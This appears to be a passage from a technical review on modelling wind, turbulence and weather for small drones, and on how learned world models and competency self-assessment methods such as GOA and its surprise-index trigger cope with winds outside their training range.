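Turbulence is the irregular variation around the mean wind. A simulator can't reproduce it realistically by drawing an unrelated random number at every step, because real gusts last for a while and vary in size from slow surges to quick jolts. The two standard models, named after Hugh Dryden and Theodore von Kármán, describe this mixture with a spectrum, a curve that shows how much of the variation comes from long gusts and how much from short ones. The Dryden spectrum for gusts along the direction of the wind is

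$$\Phi_u(\Omega)=\sigma_u^2\,\frac{2L_u}{\pi}\,\frac{1}{1+(L_u\Omega)^2}$$

The spatial frequency $\Omega$, in radians per unit of distance, is high for short gusts and low for long ones. The gust strength $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the wind speed, and the area under the curve equals $\sigma_u^2$. The length scale $L_u$ is the distance at which the correlation between the gusts at two points falls to 37%.

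Both models appear in the U.S. Military's *MIL-F-8785C, Military Specification* (1980), a document on the flying qualities of piloted aeroplanes. Cole and Wickenheiser set out its low-altitude formulas, in which heights and lengths are in feet:

$$\sigma_w=0.1\,u_{20},\qquad \sigma_u=\frac{\sigma_w}{(0.177+0.000823\,h)^{0.4}}$$

$$L_w=h,\qquad L_u=\frac{h}{(0.177+0.000823\,h)^{1.2}}$$

The subscript $w$ stands for vertical gusts. Gusts across the wind have the same strength and length scale as those along it. The constants make the bracket equal 1 at a height of 1,000 feet, where horizontal and vertical gusts have the same strength and length scale. Below that height, horizontal gusts are stronger than vertical ones.

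Take an aircraft at 150 m (492 feet) with an airspeed of 15 m/s, on a day when the wind at 6 m is 7 m/s:

1. The bracket is 0.177 + 0.000823 × 492 = 0.582.
2. The vertical gust strength is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 m/s.
3. The horizontal gust strength is 0.7 / 0.582^0.4 = 0.87 m/s.
4. The horizontal length scale is 492 / 0.582^1.2 = 942 feet, or 287 m.
5. The aircraft crosses that distance in 287 / 15 = 19 seconds.

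Horizontal gusts have a standard deviation of about 0.9 m/s and persist for about 19 seconds. Vertical gusts have a length scale of 150 m, which the aircraft crosses in 10 seconds.

A simulator can generate such gusts with very little computing. Moorhouse and Heffley's *The Status of Military Specifications with Regard to Atmospheric Turbulence* describes a method that multiplies the previous gust value by $e^{-V\Delta t/L_u}$ and adds a suitably scaled random number. In the worked case, with one-second steps, each new value is 95% of the previous one plus a random number with a standard deviation of 0.27 m/s.

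Because the gusts last so long, they don't average out over a short mission. The mean wind during any one minute would differ from the long-run mean by about 0.6 m/s (one standard deviation). Over a 60-second flight, that difference would carry an aircraft that made no correction about 35 m from where a steady wind would have put it. That is more than the 25 m margin for visiting a site in the 2025 mission, although the aircraft's planner could have corrected most of the drift.

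Even so, this turbulence is small compared with other differences between the actual wind and the wind the supervisor expects. Changing a 7 m/s tailwind into a headwind lowers the ground speed by 14 m/s, and the mean wind at 150 m could be 5 to 10 m/s stronger than the wind near the ground. Adding only Dryden turbulence to the 2025 simulation would test the aircraft's steering but leave out the larger forecast errors.

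The von Kármán model matches measured turbulence better than the Dryden model, and the military specification prefers it where feasible, but the Dryden model is easier to compute. Moorhouse and Heffley say that the difference between the models matters only for gusts at least ten times shorter than those where the Dryden curve starts to fall. In the worked case, these are gusts that repeat every 12 seconds or less. They affect how much the autopilot must correct to keep the wings level more than they affect the aircraft's position after a minute.

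Some evidence suggests that turbulence models made for large aeroplanes also suit small ones. Cole and Wickenheiser cite measurements by Patel and colleagues from a small unmanned aircraft on a "moderately gusty" day, which fitted the Dryden spectrum well. Watkins and Vino, using wind sensors on a vehicle, found similar agreement with the von Kármán spectrum. In both cases, the slow variations in wind, which do most to carry an aircraft off its route, were slightly stronger than the model predicted.

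The formulas also assume that turbulence is a frozen pattern that the aircraft flies through. MathWorks' *Dryden Wind Turbulence Model (Continuous)*, the documentation for a widely used simulation tool, states that this is valid only when the wind is slow relative to the aircraft's ground speed. A slow aircraft can easily fail to meet that condition. In the worked case, the wind at 150 m is between 11.6 and 16.7 m/s, so the aircraft's ground speed upwind is at most 3.4 m/s. The 19-second figure is therefore only a rough guide.

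### What the turbulence formulas leave out

The military models are meant to help engineers compare aircraft designs under standard conditions. Moorhouse and Heffley write that the models only need to be realistic enough for that comparison, not faithful copies of the real atmosphere. Competency self-assessment is harder because it has to forecast how a particular aircraft will perform in a given place on a given day.

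Sudden, violent gusts are the most obvious omission. The standard models draw gusts from a bell curve, but large gusts are more common in reality than the curve predicts. In the worked case, a 4 m/s gust is 4.6 standard deviations from the mean, so the bell curve puts the chance of a gust that large in a given direction at any moment at about one in 500,000. If a gust from behind builds up to 4 m/s over 30 m, an aircraft flying at 15 m/s crosses that distance in two seconds. If the aircraft has no time to respond, its airspeed falls to 11 m/s and its lift to 54% of what it was.

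Engineers can add a separate gust by hand, usually one that rises smoothly along part of a cosine curve. They can also use models with more realistic extremes, but these make results vary more from run to run, which Moorhouse and Heffley consider a drawback. In a competency assessment, the supervisor needs to know about that variation. Because of it, a set of 25 rollouts, the number used in the 2025 experiment, could easily contain none of the gusts that would end a mission.

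MathWorks lists other omissions: terrain roughness, the change of temperature with height, and wind shear (a change in the mean wind over a short distance). The military specification handles shear separately, with a test in which the wind changes direction by 90 degrees as the aircraft changes height. The engineers based this test on the winds at the time of an accident, and those winds gave no obvious sign of danger.

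Temperature differences produce thermals, columns of rising air over warm ground with sinking air around them. In the Dryden model, upward and downward gusts soon cancel out, but in real wind an aircraft can spend much longer in sinking air. An aircraft that loses 1.25 m of height per second with its motor off needs 80% more useful power to stay level in air sinking at 1 m/s than in still air, because it has to climb at 1 m/s relative to the air. The 2025 experiment had no vertical wind, although battery level was one of its three outcomes.

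Buildings, trees and hills also leave wakes of disturbed air behind them, so the wind can differ greatly between two points on one route.

### Computing the flow around buildings and hills

The most realistic simulations use computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which divides the air into small cells and solves the equations of fluid motion in each. *DroneWiS* (Zhang and Agrawal, 2024) automates this process for drone testing. The software divides a three-dimensional model of a real place into one-metre cubes and identifies which ones contain an obstacle. A CFD program then computes the wind in the empty cubes. During a simulated flight, the software applies the wind computed for the drone's position.

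They compared the results with those of AirSim, a popular drone simulator whose wind blows straight through obstacles. In one test, a drone took off between two buildings in a 20 m/s wind, as in a crash reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration. With the computed wind, the drone climbed almost undisturbed until it reached roof height, where the wind pushed it off course. In AirSim, the wind acted on the drone from the ground up, and the drone followed a smooth curve. An aircraft that assessed its mission from the wind at that launch point would have based its forecast on almost calm air.

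The comparison shows that buildings can completely change a simulated flight. Zhang and Agrawal did not measure any real wind, so the comparison does not show whether the computed wind was right. They acknowledge that their results need checking in real conditions.

Measurements on Bolund, a hill only 11 m high, give an idea of how accurate CFD can be. Achermann, Stastny and colleagues (2024), in *WindSeer*, compare errors in the predicted speed-up, the change in wind speed that the hill causes. The best of the CFD models they cite had an average error of 15% but took hours to run, which is too long for a supervisor who wants an assessment shortly before launch. Models that finished within 15 minutes had errors of 26.5 to 32.4%, hardly better than the 33.5% from assuming the same wind everywhere. Many CFD models also compute only the time-averaged flow, which shows where the air is sheltered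 or fast but contains no individual gusts.

### Rain, ice, temperature and air density

Warm air is less dense than cold air, so a wing produces less lift in it at the same speed. Conlon and colleagues kept the temperature at 288 kelvin (15°C) in every mission. At 35°C, the air is about 6.5% less dense, and an aircraft has to fly about 3% faster for the same lift. Altitude has a larger effect. At 2,000 m above sea level, the aircraft has to fly about 10% faster.

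Cold reduces the energy a lithium battery can deliver because it slows the chemical reactions and raises internal resistance. An aircraft taken from a warm vehicle on a freezing day may therefore have less flying time than usual, even with a full charge.

Ice is more dangerous. It roughens the wing and changes its shape, which adds drag and lowers the greatest lift coefficient the wing can reach before it stalls. If that coefficient falls by 20%, the aircraft's minimum speed for level flight rises by 12%, before counting the weight of the ice. Ice can also block the tube that measures airspeed, so the autopilot may lose a reliable reading just when the minimum safe speed has risen. Rain can get into the airspeed sensor or blur a camera lens, and a mission to photograph six sites can fail because of bad pictures even if the aircraft reaches every site.

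### How well can anyone know the wind?

Before a flight, the supervisor has the weather forecast. Achermann and colleagues note that current weather models resolve the wind only over several kilometres and hours. The 2025 mission area, a few hundred metres across, would fit inside one cell of such a model. The forecast would therefore give one wind for the entire mission, and the software would again be using a constant wind vector.

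Even a perfect measurement at one point can be a poor guide to the wind nearby. In three field campaigns, researchers put up masts with wind sensors on hilly land. When Achermann and colleagues used the reading from one mast to estimate the wind at all the others, the average error in wind speed was 2.5 m/s. The error would probably be smaller over flat land or higher up, because the researchers chose these sites for their complicated airflow and the masts measured the wind no more than 100 m above the ground.

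Achermann and colleagues built WindSeer, a neural network that takes a terrain map and a few readings of horizontal wind, and predicts the three-dimensional wind and the strength of turbulence throughout a block of air. They trained it entirely on more than 7,000 CFD simulations of wind over Swiss terrain. The simulations took over 9,000 hours of processor time, but the trained network predicted the wind in a small block in about 0.02 seconds on a computer light enough for a drone to carry.

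During a flight, the aircraft can estimate the wind by using the wind triangle in reverse. It gets its ground velocity from satellite navigation and subtracts its velocity through the air to find the wind. But a small error in a large velocity becomes a large error in the wind estimate. At an airspeed of 15 m/s, a heading error of 3 degrees creates a false crosswind of 0.8 m/s, about as strong as the gusts in the worked case. The usual sensors on a small fixed-wing aircraft can't measure vertical wind at all.

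Achermann and colleagues tested WindSeer on such estimates by flying several small aircraft at once over Swiss mountains. They gave the network the measurements from one aircraft and checked its predictions against measurements from the flights. They again compared the network with simply assuming the average measured wind everywhere.

| Average error | Same wind everywhere | WindSeer |
|---|---|---|
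| Masts: wind speed | 2.50 m/s | 2.07 m/s |
| Masts: vertical wind | 0.72 m/s | 0.41 m/s |
| Flights: wind speed | 0.65 m/s | 0.86 m/s |
| Flights: vertical wind | 0.46 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

With data from the masts, WindSeer predicted both wind speed and vertical wind better than the simple average. In flight, it predicted vertical wind better but wind speed worse. The researchers explain that gusts and sensor errors were about as large as the real differences in wind speed between places, so the measurements gave the network little useful information. Until small aircraft carry better wind sensors, they suggest giving WindSeer data from nearby weather stations. The improvement in vertical wind is still valuable because an aircraft needs a lot of power to hold its height in sinking air.

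Like the simulations it learned from, WindSeer predicts a time-averaged wind without individual gusts and doesn't model thermals. It also does badly when its measurements come from the sheltered side of a hill. In one test, it used 120 seconds of flight data to predict the wind for the next 120 seconds. The mission in the 2025 experiment lasted 60 seconds, so it would have ended before the aircraft had collected that much data.

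An example shows how much these errors can affect an assessment. Suppose an aircraft with an airspeed of 15 m/s has to cover 400 m upwind in 60 seconds, and the forecast wind at its height is 7 m/s. If the wind stays at 7 m/s, the aircraft covers 480 m and succeeds every time. If gusts also make the mean wind over the minute vary by 0.6 m/s, as in the worked case, it succeeds about 99% of the time. But if the forecast also has a standard error of 2 m/s, the chance of success drops to about 74%. Halving that error to 1 m/s would raise it to about 88%.

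Software could include this uncertainty by drawing a different mean wind for each rollout, with a spread that matches the forecast's past errors. The range of outcomes would be more realistic than one from a single constant wind if the world model predicts the aircraft's motion correctly in all the winds drawn.

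## What happens to a learned world model when the weather leaves its training range?

A world model can predict well in the winds its training flights covered and badly in others. Researchers call a difference between training and operating conditions a distribution shift. The rollouts don't show that a shift has occurred, because the software produces a full set of plausible flight paths either way.

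Training adjusts the network's parameters, $\theta$, until the average error over the training winds is small:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p_{\text{train}}}\left[\text{error}(\theta,w)\right]$$

On the day of the mission, the wind $w$ comes from a different distribution, $p_{\text{use}}$, and the supervisor needs the model's error to be small under $p_{\text{use}}$. If very few training flights had wind above 5 m/s, errors in stronger winds barely affect the average training error, so training does little to reduce them.

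Part of the wind also goes unobserved. Let $o$ stand for what the software knows about the wind, such as the forecast speed, and $u$ for everything else, such as a gust that is about to arrive. Even with unlimited training data, the network can learn only a blend:

$$p_{\text{train}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,o)=\int p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,o,u)\;p_{\text{train}}(u\mid s_t,a_t,o)\,du$$

The first term inside the integral describes the physics of flight, which is the same every day. The second is how often each unobserved condition occurred in training. If gusts are stronger on the day of the mission than in training, the average over these conditions is wrong, even though the forecast wind speed occurred in training.

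### Unfamiliar winds, unfamiliar gusts and wrong wind maps

The simplest failure occurs when the wind is stronger than any in the training data. A steady, uniform wind should be easy to handle, because engineers can write the wind triangle into a model by hand. Conlon and colleagues instead had their network learn the effect of wind from data. They aimed for it to generalise to new data from the training distribution, which is easier than generalising to winds outside it.

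The network's design suggests that its predicted drift would level off in a strong enough wind. It uses a gated recurrent unit, a common building block whose internal values stay between −1 and 1, so the predicted drift has a limit unless the wind also reaches the output by another route.

Suppose the predicted drift levels off at 5 m/s and the real wind is 7 m/s. The remaining 2 m/s displaces an uncorrected path by 20 m after ten seconds, which is as far ahead as the network learned to predict. This is still within the 25 m radius for visiting a site. After 60 seconds the displacement is 120 m, almost five times the radius.

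Wind can also stay within the training range but vary over time differently than it did in training. The table shows the drift of an aircraft that makes no corrections, in gusts with a standard deviation of 1 m/s along one axis. Only gust duration differs between rows.

| How long the gusts last | Typical drift after 60 seconds | Chance of drifting less than 25 m |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 8 m | 99.9% |
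| About 20 seconds | 40 m | 47% |
| The whole minute | 60 m | 32% |

A world model trained on one-second gusts, which mostly cancel out, would forecast a spread of 8 m on a day when the real spread was 40 m, even though its training data covered every wind speed that day.

Finally, a correct network can be given the wrong wind. A 2 m/s error in the planner's wind map causes the same 120 m error as a network that misses 2 m/s of drift, but better wind measurements would help here rather than more training flights.

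An error in the map can also compound. Suppose the wind increases by 2 m/s for every 100 m downwind, and the map is 0.5 m/s too low everywhere. The real aircraft drifts ahead of the predicted one into stronger wind, while the software looks up the weaker wind further back. After 60 seconds the position error is 58 m, instead of the 30 m that a constant 0.5 m/s error would cause. If the wind decreased downwind at the same rate, the error would be only 17 m.

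### What replanning repairs and a forecast hides

The 120 m figure assumes that the path is never corrected. In flight, the planner receives a new position every second, so the 2 m/s error displaces the aircraft by only 2 m before the next correction. The planner still misjudges where the aircraft will be ten seconds ahead, but that matters less as the site gets closer. An aircraft that replans can therefore reach a site that it would miss by 120 m without corrections.

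Replanning can't recover the time or energy lost to an unexpectedly strong wind. For example, an aircraft with an airspeed of 15 m/s might have to fly 550 m upwind within 60 seconds. In the expected wind of 5 m/s, it arrives after 55 seconds, but in a wind of 7 m/s, it needs 69 seconds. It could still arrive in time by raising its airspeed to about 16.2 m/s, but that would take roughly 25% more power if most of its power goes to overcoming air resistance, so the battery forecast would be wrong instead of the timing forecast.

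A pre-flight rollout from the learned model shows none of this. There is no real aircraft to observe, so the model's own prediction replaces each new observation and no prediction error can appear. Every rollout of the upwind leg predicts arrival after about 55 seconds. Rollouts from a simulator such as Gazebo likewise can't reveal errors in the simulator's wind.

The planner can make the forecast still more optimistic. It picks the candidate sequence that the model scores highest, which favours sequences whose scores are too high. If 1,000 candidates are equally good and the model's errors are normally distributed, the chosen sequence's score will be too high by about 3.2 standard deviations of the error. The same model then produces the forecast, so the forecast contains the same error. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* describes a partial safeguard,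 which is to plan with one network and forecast with another. But networks trained on the same flights could both be wrong about the same winds.

Multi-step prediction is difficult even when the weather doesn't change. *Uncertainty-Aware World Model for Aerial Image-Goal Navigation* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared models that predict what a drone's camera will show several steps ahead. Two earlier models accumulated substantial errors as they fed their own predictions back in. The researchers trained their model over eight such steps to reduce this accumulation.

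### Why more rollouts don't help

Running more rollouts reduces the sampling error in a forecast, but has no effect on an error in the model. If $\hat p$ is the success rate among $N$ independent rollouts, $p_{\text{model}}$ is the rate that infinitely many rollouts would give, and $p_{\text{real}}$ is the rate in real flights, the average squared error of the forecast is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat p-p_{\text{real}})^2\right]=\frac{p_{\text{model}}(1-p_{\text{model}})}{N}+(p_{\text{model}}-p_{\text{real}})^2$$

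Only the first term contains $N$. The table shows the result for a model that implies an 80% success rate when the real rate is 50%.

| Rollouts | Range containing about 95% of forecasts | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64–96% | 31.0 |
| 100 | 72–88% | 30.3 |
| 2,500 | 78–82% | 30.0 |

Running 100 times as many rollouts reduces the error by one percentage point. It also makes the competency report more misleading, because the range narrows around the wrong answer. Conlon and colleagues ran 25 rollouts in 46.7 seconds, so 2,500 would take about 78 minutes at the same rate.

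### World models that predict a spread of outcomes

Unlike a network that makes a single best guess, a generative world model produces a different plausible future each time it runs. The researchers behind the 2022 *Competency Assessment* paper built one with a recurrent variational autoencoder, which works as follows:

1. During training, an encoder network reads the states and actions so far and produces a distribution over a few hidden numbers, $z_t$. These can stand for influences that the state leaves out.
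2. A decoder network predicts the next state from the current state, the action, $z_t$ and a memory of earlier steps.
3. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises any difference between the encoder's distribution and a simple fixed one, called the prior.
4. To make a forecast, the software discards the encoder and draws each $z_t$ from the prior. Different draws give different flight paths.

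The training loss adds up the two aims over the whole sequence:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t}\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_{0:t},a_{0:t},z_t)\right]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[q(z_t)\,\|\,p(z_t)\right]\Big)$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's distribution, $p(z_t)$ is the prior, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The researchers raised the weight $\beta$ from zero to above one during training, because otherwise one aim can dominate the other.

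They tested the model on two simulated tasks that don't involve aircraft. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright. In Pusher, a two-jointed arm has to push a ball to a target. Each task had a version with random noise in the actions and one without added noise. Pusher also had a version in which the arm's strength varied between 50% and 100%. The model could not observe this variation, much as an aircraft may be unable to observe the wind.

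The researchers compared the autoencoder with a deterministic recurrent network, which always gives the same answer for the same input, and a probabilistic network without memory, which predicts a bell curve for each step. They evaluated the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and stating 50% every time scores 0.25.

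| Test | Recurrent autoencoder | Probabilistic network without memory | Deterministic recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, noisy | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, noisy | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

The autoencoder did best in every test. The deterministic network can only forecast certain success or certain failure, so its score equals the share of its forecasts that were wrong, which was nearly half in the noisy CartPole task. The probabilistic network did worse there than a constant forecast of 50%, so a model that outputs probabilities may still forecast the outcome of a whole task poorly. In Pusher, the probabilistic network's forecasts clustered near 0% and 100%, while the autoencoder's came closest to the observed success rates.

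The autoencoder scored lowest in the test with hidden arm strength, which seems encouraging for hidden wind, but scores from tasks with different success rates aren't directly comparable, and a weaker arm may have made the results easier to guess. The larger problem is that the prior stays fixed after training, so on a gustier day the software would draw its hidden numbers from the same distribution and forecast the spread it learned in training. The researchers acknowledge that their model covers only aleatoric uncertainty, and they leave conditions outside the training distribution to future work.

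In a follow-up paper, *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023) added epistemic uncertainty by putting a probability distribution over the network's parameters as well as its outputs. They report calibrated forecasts of outcomes over full trajectories in two reinforcement learning problems, and note that the interaction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can greatly change long forecasts.

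### Training in more kinds of wind

The most direct remedy is to randomize the wind in the simulator so that the training flights cover more of the conditions the aircraft might meet. Even plentiful data can have large gaps. Zhu and colleagues first took short segments from existing drone flights, but most turned by less than 15 degrees. A model trained on these segments would have been unreliable in sharp turns, so they generated new ones with a wide range of turns.

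Training flights have to cover many combinations of wind properties. Ten wind speeds, five gust strengths, five gust durations and four levels of vertical wind make 1,000 combinations, so even the 40,000 training flights of the 2025 experiment would provide an average of only 40 flights for each.

A model trained on everything from calm air to a gale also forecasts poorly if the current wind isn't one of its inputs. Its forecast would be a mixture of all those conditions, which wouldn't help a supervisor choose between a calm morning and a windy afternoon.

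More training data can even coincide with worse performance. In *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning*, Murillo-González and Liu (2025) tested a simulated quadrotor that had to fly through five gates while the wind switched at random between preset patterns. It had no wind sensor and received no signal when the wind changed. In one of three test environments, a standard model earned an average reward of 279 after training on 100,000 state transitions, but only 64 after 5 million.

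The cause of this result is uncertain. The researchers suggest that the larger dataset contained more hidden wind patterns, which impaired the model. This is doubtful because the environment had only three patterns, which switched every 15 to 45 steps, so even the smaller dataset would have contained about 3,000 switches. The averages also come from only ten test flights each. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a larger training set makes a model safer to rely on.

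### Ensembles

The standard model in that experiment was an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task separately. Each of its five networks predicted an average next state, $\mu_m$, and a variance, $\sigma_m^2$. The total variance of an ensemble with $M$ networks has two parts:

$$\text{total variance}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

The uncertainty in an ensemble's predictions has two parts. The noise that the networks predict is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread among their mean predictions is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The training data force these means to be similar in familiar conditions but not elsewhere, so a wide spread can be a sign of unfamiliar wind.

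Suppose the wind is 7 m/s, but five networks predict the drift that winds of 5.0, 5.2, 5.5, 5.7 and 6.1 m/s would cause. Their disagreement shows that something is wrong but understates the error. After 60 seconds, the predicted drifts range from 300 to 366 m, while the real drift is 420 m.

The drifts have a standard deviation of 23 m when each rollout keeps one network throughout, but only 3 m when the software picks a new network at random every second, because the errors then largely cancel. Switching networks this way treats a lasting gap in the model's knowledge as if it were brief, random noise.

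Two of the failures described earlier can leave an ensemble's networks in complete agreement. If the wind map is wrong, every network receives the same wrong wind. If gusts last longer than they did in training, the wind at each moment still resembles the training data, so networks that predict one second at a time should still agree.

An ensemble does not necessarily produce better behaviour either. Murillo-González and Liu also simulated a wheeled robot on four kinds of rough terrain, with 50 trips on each. The robot completed 56 to 86% of its trips when it planned with an ensemble, and 82 to 100% when it used a simple physical model of a steered vehicle. A simple rule that holds everywhere can be more useful than a flexible model that is reliable only near its training data. This is a good argument for building the effect of steady wind into an aircraft's model by hand.

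### Working out the hidden conditions from recent data

An aircraft can't measure every property of the wind, but its recent response to its controls gives clues. Murillo-González and Liu gave a second copy of their ensemble an extra input based on these clues. Their software keeps a running estimate of how recent states, actions and next states are related. When that relationship changes enough, the software assigns a new label, which they call a situation. The ensemble receives the current label along with the state and action.

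With the label, the quadrotor's overall reward was 34% higher after the smaller amount of training and 44% higher after the larger amount. In the environment where more data sharply reduced the plain ensemble's reward, the labelled version's reward fell only from 280 to 191.

The wheeled robot's model also transferred from simulation to a real vehicle without further training. It completed all ten trials on a course of mulch, grass, mud and concrete, which no competing method did. This is good evidence that recent motion can reveal hidden conditions outside a simulator, but the trials were on the ground and did not test the effects of wind.

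The quadrotor experiment used the same sets of wind patterns for training and testing, so it doesn't show what happens when the wind matches no earlier pattern. The researchers also measured how well the drone flew but not whether it could forecast its own performance, which competency self-assessment requires.

The software also can't infer a label before take-off, when the supervisor is deciding whether to launch, because it has no recent flight data. In flight, the label describes the current wind, so keeping it for a 60-second rollout means assuming that the wind won't switch again.

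### Adapting the model during flight

Online adaptation goes further and changes the model's predictions as new measurements arrive. One common design splits the model into a part that stays fixed in flight and a small part that changes quickly:

$$\hat f(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\,c$$

A network learns the functions $\phi$ in advance from flights in various conditions. In flight, the software adjusts only the coefficients $c$. There are few coefficients, so a few measurements are enough to estimate them. If $\phi$ leaves out a wind effect, no choice of $c$ can represent it.

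*ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places Neural-Fly, a method for agile flight in strong winds (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022), in this family. Success in holding a course would not show that such a method can forecast a mission. Holding a course requires knowing the current force on the aircraft, while forecasting battery level a minute ahead requires knowing what the wind will do during that minute.

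Zhang and colleagues designed ε-WM for changes that arrive suddenly and then last, such as a robot arm picking up a heavy object. It combines three networks that stay fixed during use and adjusts their predictions in three ways:

- A fast correction responds at once to a prediction error, then loses half its strength about every three steps, or 0.15 seconds.
- A slow correction builds up over several steps and does not fade.
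- A set of weights shifts towards whichever network has recently predicted best.

Five of the six tests used simulated robots, and in these ε-WM's errors were 16 to 34% smaller than the best rival's. The sixth used ALFA, a public set of recordings of real fixed-wing flights in which the engine or control surfaces failed. The recordings cover faults, not weather, but they are the closest thing to a flight test of these methods. Each model received 3.2 seconds of flight data and predicted the next two seconds.

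On the real flights, ε-WM's error was 13.1% below that of the best competing model. The test set contained only 14 flights, and the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. ε-WM's error was 17.3% below that of a plain network that did not adapt, and the interval for that difference excludes zero.

Four of the five other adaptive methods did worse than the plain network on these flights. One of them, which retrains its network slightly on the last 16 steps, had an error about 500 times that of ε-WM. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the plain network was trained on two-second forecasts while most of the adaptive methods were trained to predict one step at a time. It still shows that adaptation can make a forecast much worse.

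Adaptation also has a training range. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on a simulated running robot with altered gravity, joint damping and body mass, then tested them with more extreme values. ε-WM's lead over the next-best method shrank to 5.9%, with an interval that again includes zero. MOLe, which had come second on the real flights, had more than 1,000 times the error of ε-WM.

The flight test was much easier than a pre-flight assessment because the models had to forecast only two seconds ahead, whereas the mission in the 2025 experiment lasted 60 seconds. The models also received the autopilot's actual commands for those two seconds, which a pre-flight assessment would have to predict.

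Faults and wind also differ in how long they last. A broken aileron stays broken, so ε-WM can reasonably hold its slow correction constant throughout a forecast, but a gust fades. If the software detects a 1 m/s gust of the kind that lasts about 20 seconds and holds the correction constant, it forecasts 60 m of drift over the next minute, when the expected drift is about 19 m. The 60 m forecast would be right for a lasting change in the average wind, and a few seconds of data may not be enough to distinguish such a change from a gust.

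### Assessing an aircraft that adapts

Adaptation also changes the system that the supervisor is asking about. Under the definition of competence that Israelsen and colleagues use, the agent includes the software's models. If those models change in flight, the agent is not quite the same at the end of the mission as when it made the forecast.

A pre-flight assessment therefore has to simulate the adaptation as well as the flight, which takes two models. The first represents the real air, with a wind that the software draws for each rollout and hides from the simulated aircraft. The second is the aircraft's onboard model, which starts with the forecast wind and adapts to simulated measurements. These rollouts would include the time and battery charge lost while the aircraft adjusts. They would also need more computing, and their accuracy would still depend on whether the drawn winds resembled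 the real ones.

Past flights are harder to interpret for the same reason. In its tests, ε-WM cleared its corrections before each prediction and left its main networks unchanged, so every test started from the same system. Other methods keep what they learn. MOLe, for example, adds new models when it encounters new situations, so on its fiftieth flight an aircraft could be using models that did not exist on its first. A success rate over all 50 flights would then combine results from different systems.

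Successful adaptation can hide that a mission is failing. Once the aircraft on the upwind leg has adapted to the 7 m/s wind, its model again predicts the next second of flight accurately. But the aircraft will arrive after 69 seconds instead of 55, so small prediction errors in flight don't show that the pre-flight assessment still holds.

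## Can the aircraft notice a change in flight and revise its assessment in time?

To detect that a mission is falling behind schedule, the software has to compare the flight with what the pre-flight rollouts predicted for the same moment. Event-Triggered GOA, which Conlon and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes this comparison at every time step and runs new rollouts only when the match is poor. The researchers tested it on ground vehicles.

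### The surprise index

The software measures the match with a surprise index, the total probability a model gives to observations less likely than the one made. Suppose the rollouts give these probabilities for the number of sites an aircraft will have visited after 30 seconds:

| Sites visited | Predicted probability | Surprise index if this happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0 |
| One | 25% | 0.15 |
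| Two | 60% | 0.40 |
| Three | 10% | 0.05 |

If the aircraft has visited three sites, the only less likely outcome was visiting none, so the index is 0.05. An index near zero means the observation was very surprising, whether it is good or bad for the mission.

For a quantity that varies continuously, such as position, the index runs from 0 to 1. If the predictions follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the index for an observation $o$ is the area in the two tails beyond it:

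$$\mathrm{SI}=2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{|o-\mu|}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. If the rollouts put the aircraft 300 m along its route after 20 seconds, with a standard deviation of 20 m, then an aircraft at 310 m has an index of 0.62 and one at 340 m has an index of 0.046.

The software computes an index for every quantity on a list $I$ that the designer chooses, and takes the lowest. The result is the model quality assessment (MQA), the Colorado group's in-flight measure of model validity:

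$$\mathrm{MQA}_t=\min_{i\in I}\ \mathrm{SI}(s_{t,i},\pi_{t,i})$$

In this formula $s_{t,i}$ is the observed value of quantity $i$ at time $t$, and $\pi_{t,i}$ is the distribution the rollouts predicted for it.

### Event-Triggered GOA step by step

1. Before the mission, the software receives the world model, the task, the outcome thresholds, the list of quantities to monitor and a trigger threshold, $\delta$.
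2. It runs rollouts from the starting state and stores the predicted distribution of each monitored quantity at each time step.
3. It computes GOA from the same rollouts and reports the score to the supervisor.
4. During the mission, it takes an observation at each time step and retrieves the stored predictions for that step.
5. It computes the MQA.
6. If the MQA is above $\delta$, it waits for the next observation.
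7. If the MQA is below $\delta$, it runs new rollouts of the rest of the task from the current state, replaces the stored predictions, and reports a new GOA score.

Unlike classifiers that learn to recognise a robot in trouble, the monitoring needs no examples of failure. It also takes little computing time. In the robot tests described below, the MQA took about 0.003 seconds to compute, and a new GOA took about 46 seconds.

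### The simulated deliveries

In the 2023 test, a simulated vehicle had to deliver cargo to one of three places on a 50-by-50 grid. Driving over too many craters would break it, and dust zones made its movements erratic. It could detect obstacles up to 10 squares away. The software monitored the number of craters and the number of dust zones in view, with a trigger threshold of 0.05, and sent the vehicle to whichever destination had the highest GOA.

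Conlon and colleagues compared this method with a random choice of destination and with a single GOA assessment at the start, using 100 deliveries for each. When the obstacles stayed in their expected positions, both kinds of assessment did equally well and beat the random choice. When the obstacles moved at time step 10 without notice to the vehicle, Event-Triggered GOA completed significantly more deliveries than either alternative.

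In a second experiment, obstacles appeared at step 10 and vanished at step 30, or the reverse. Over 100 runs of each sequence, the reported confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they vanished. A supervisor could therefore also learn that a mission had become easier than expected.

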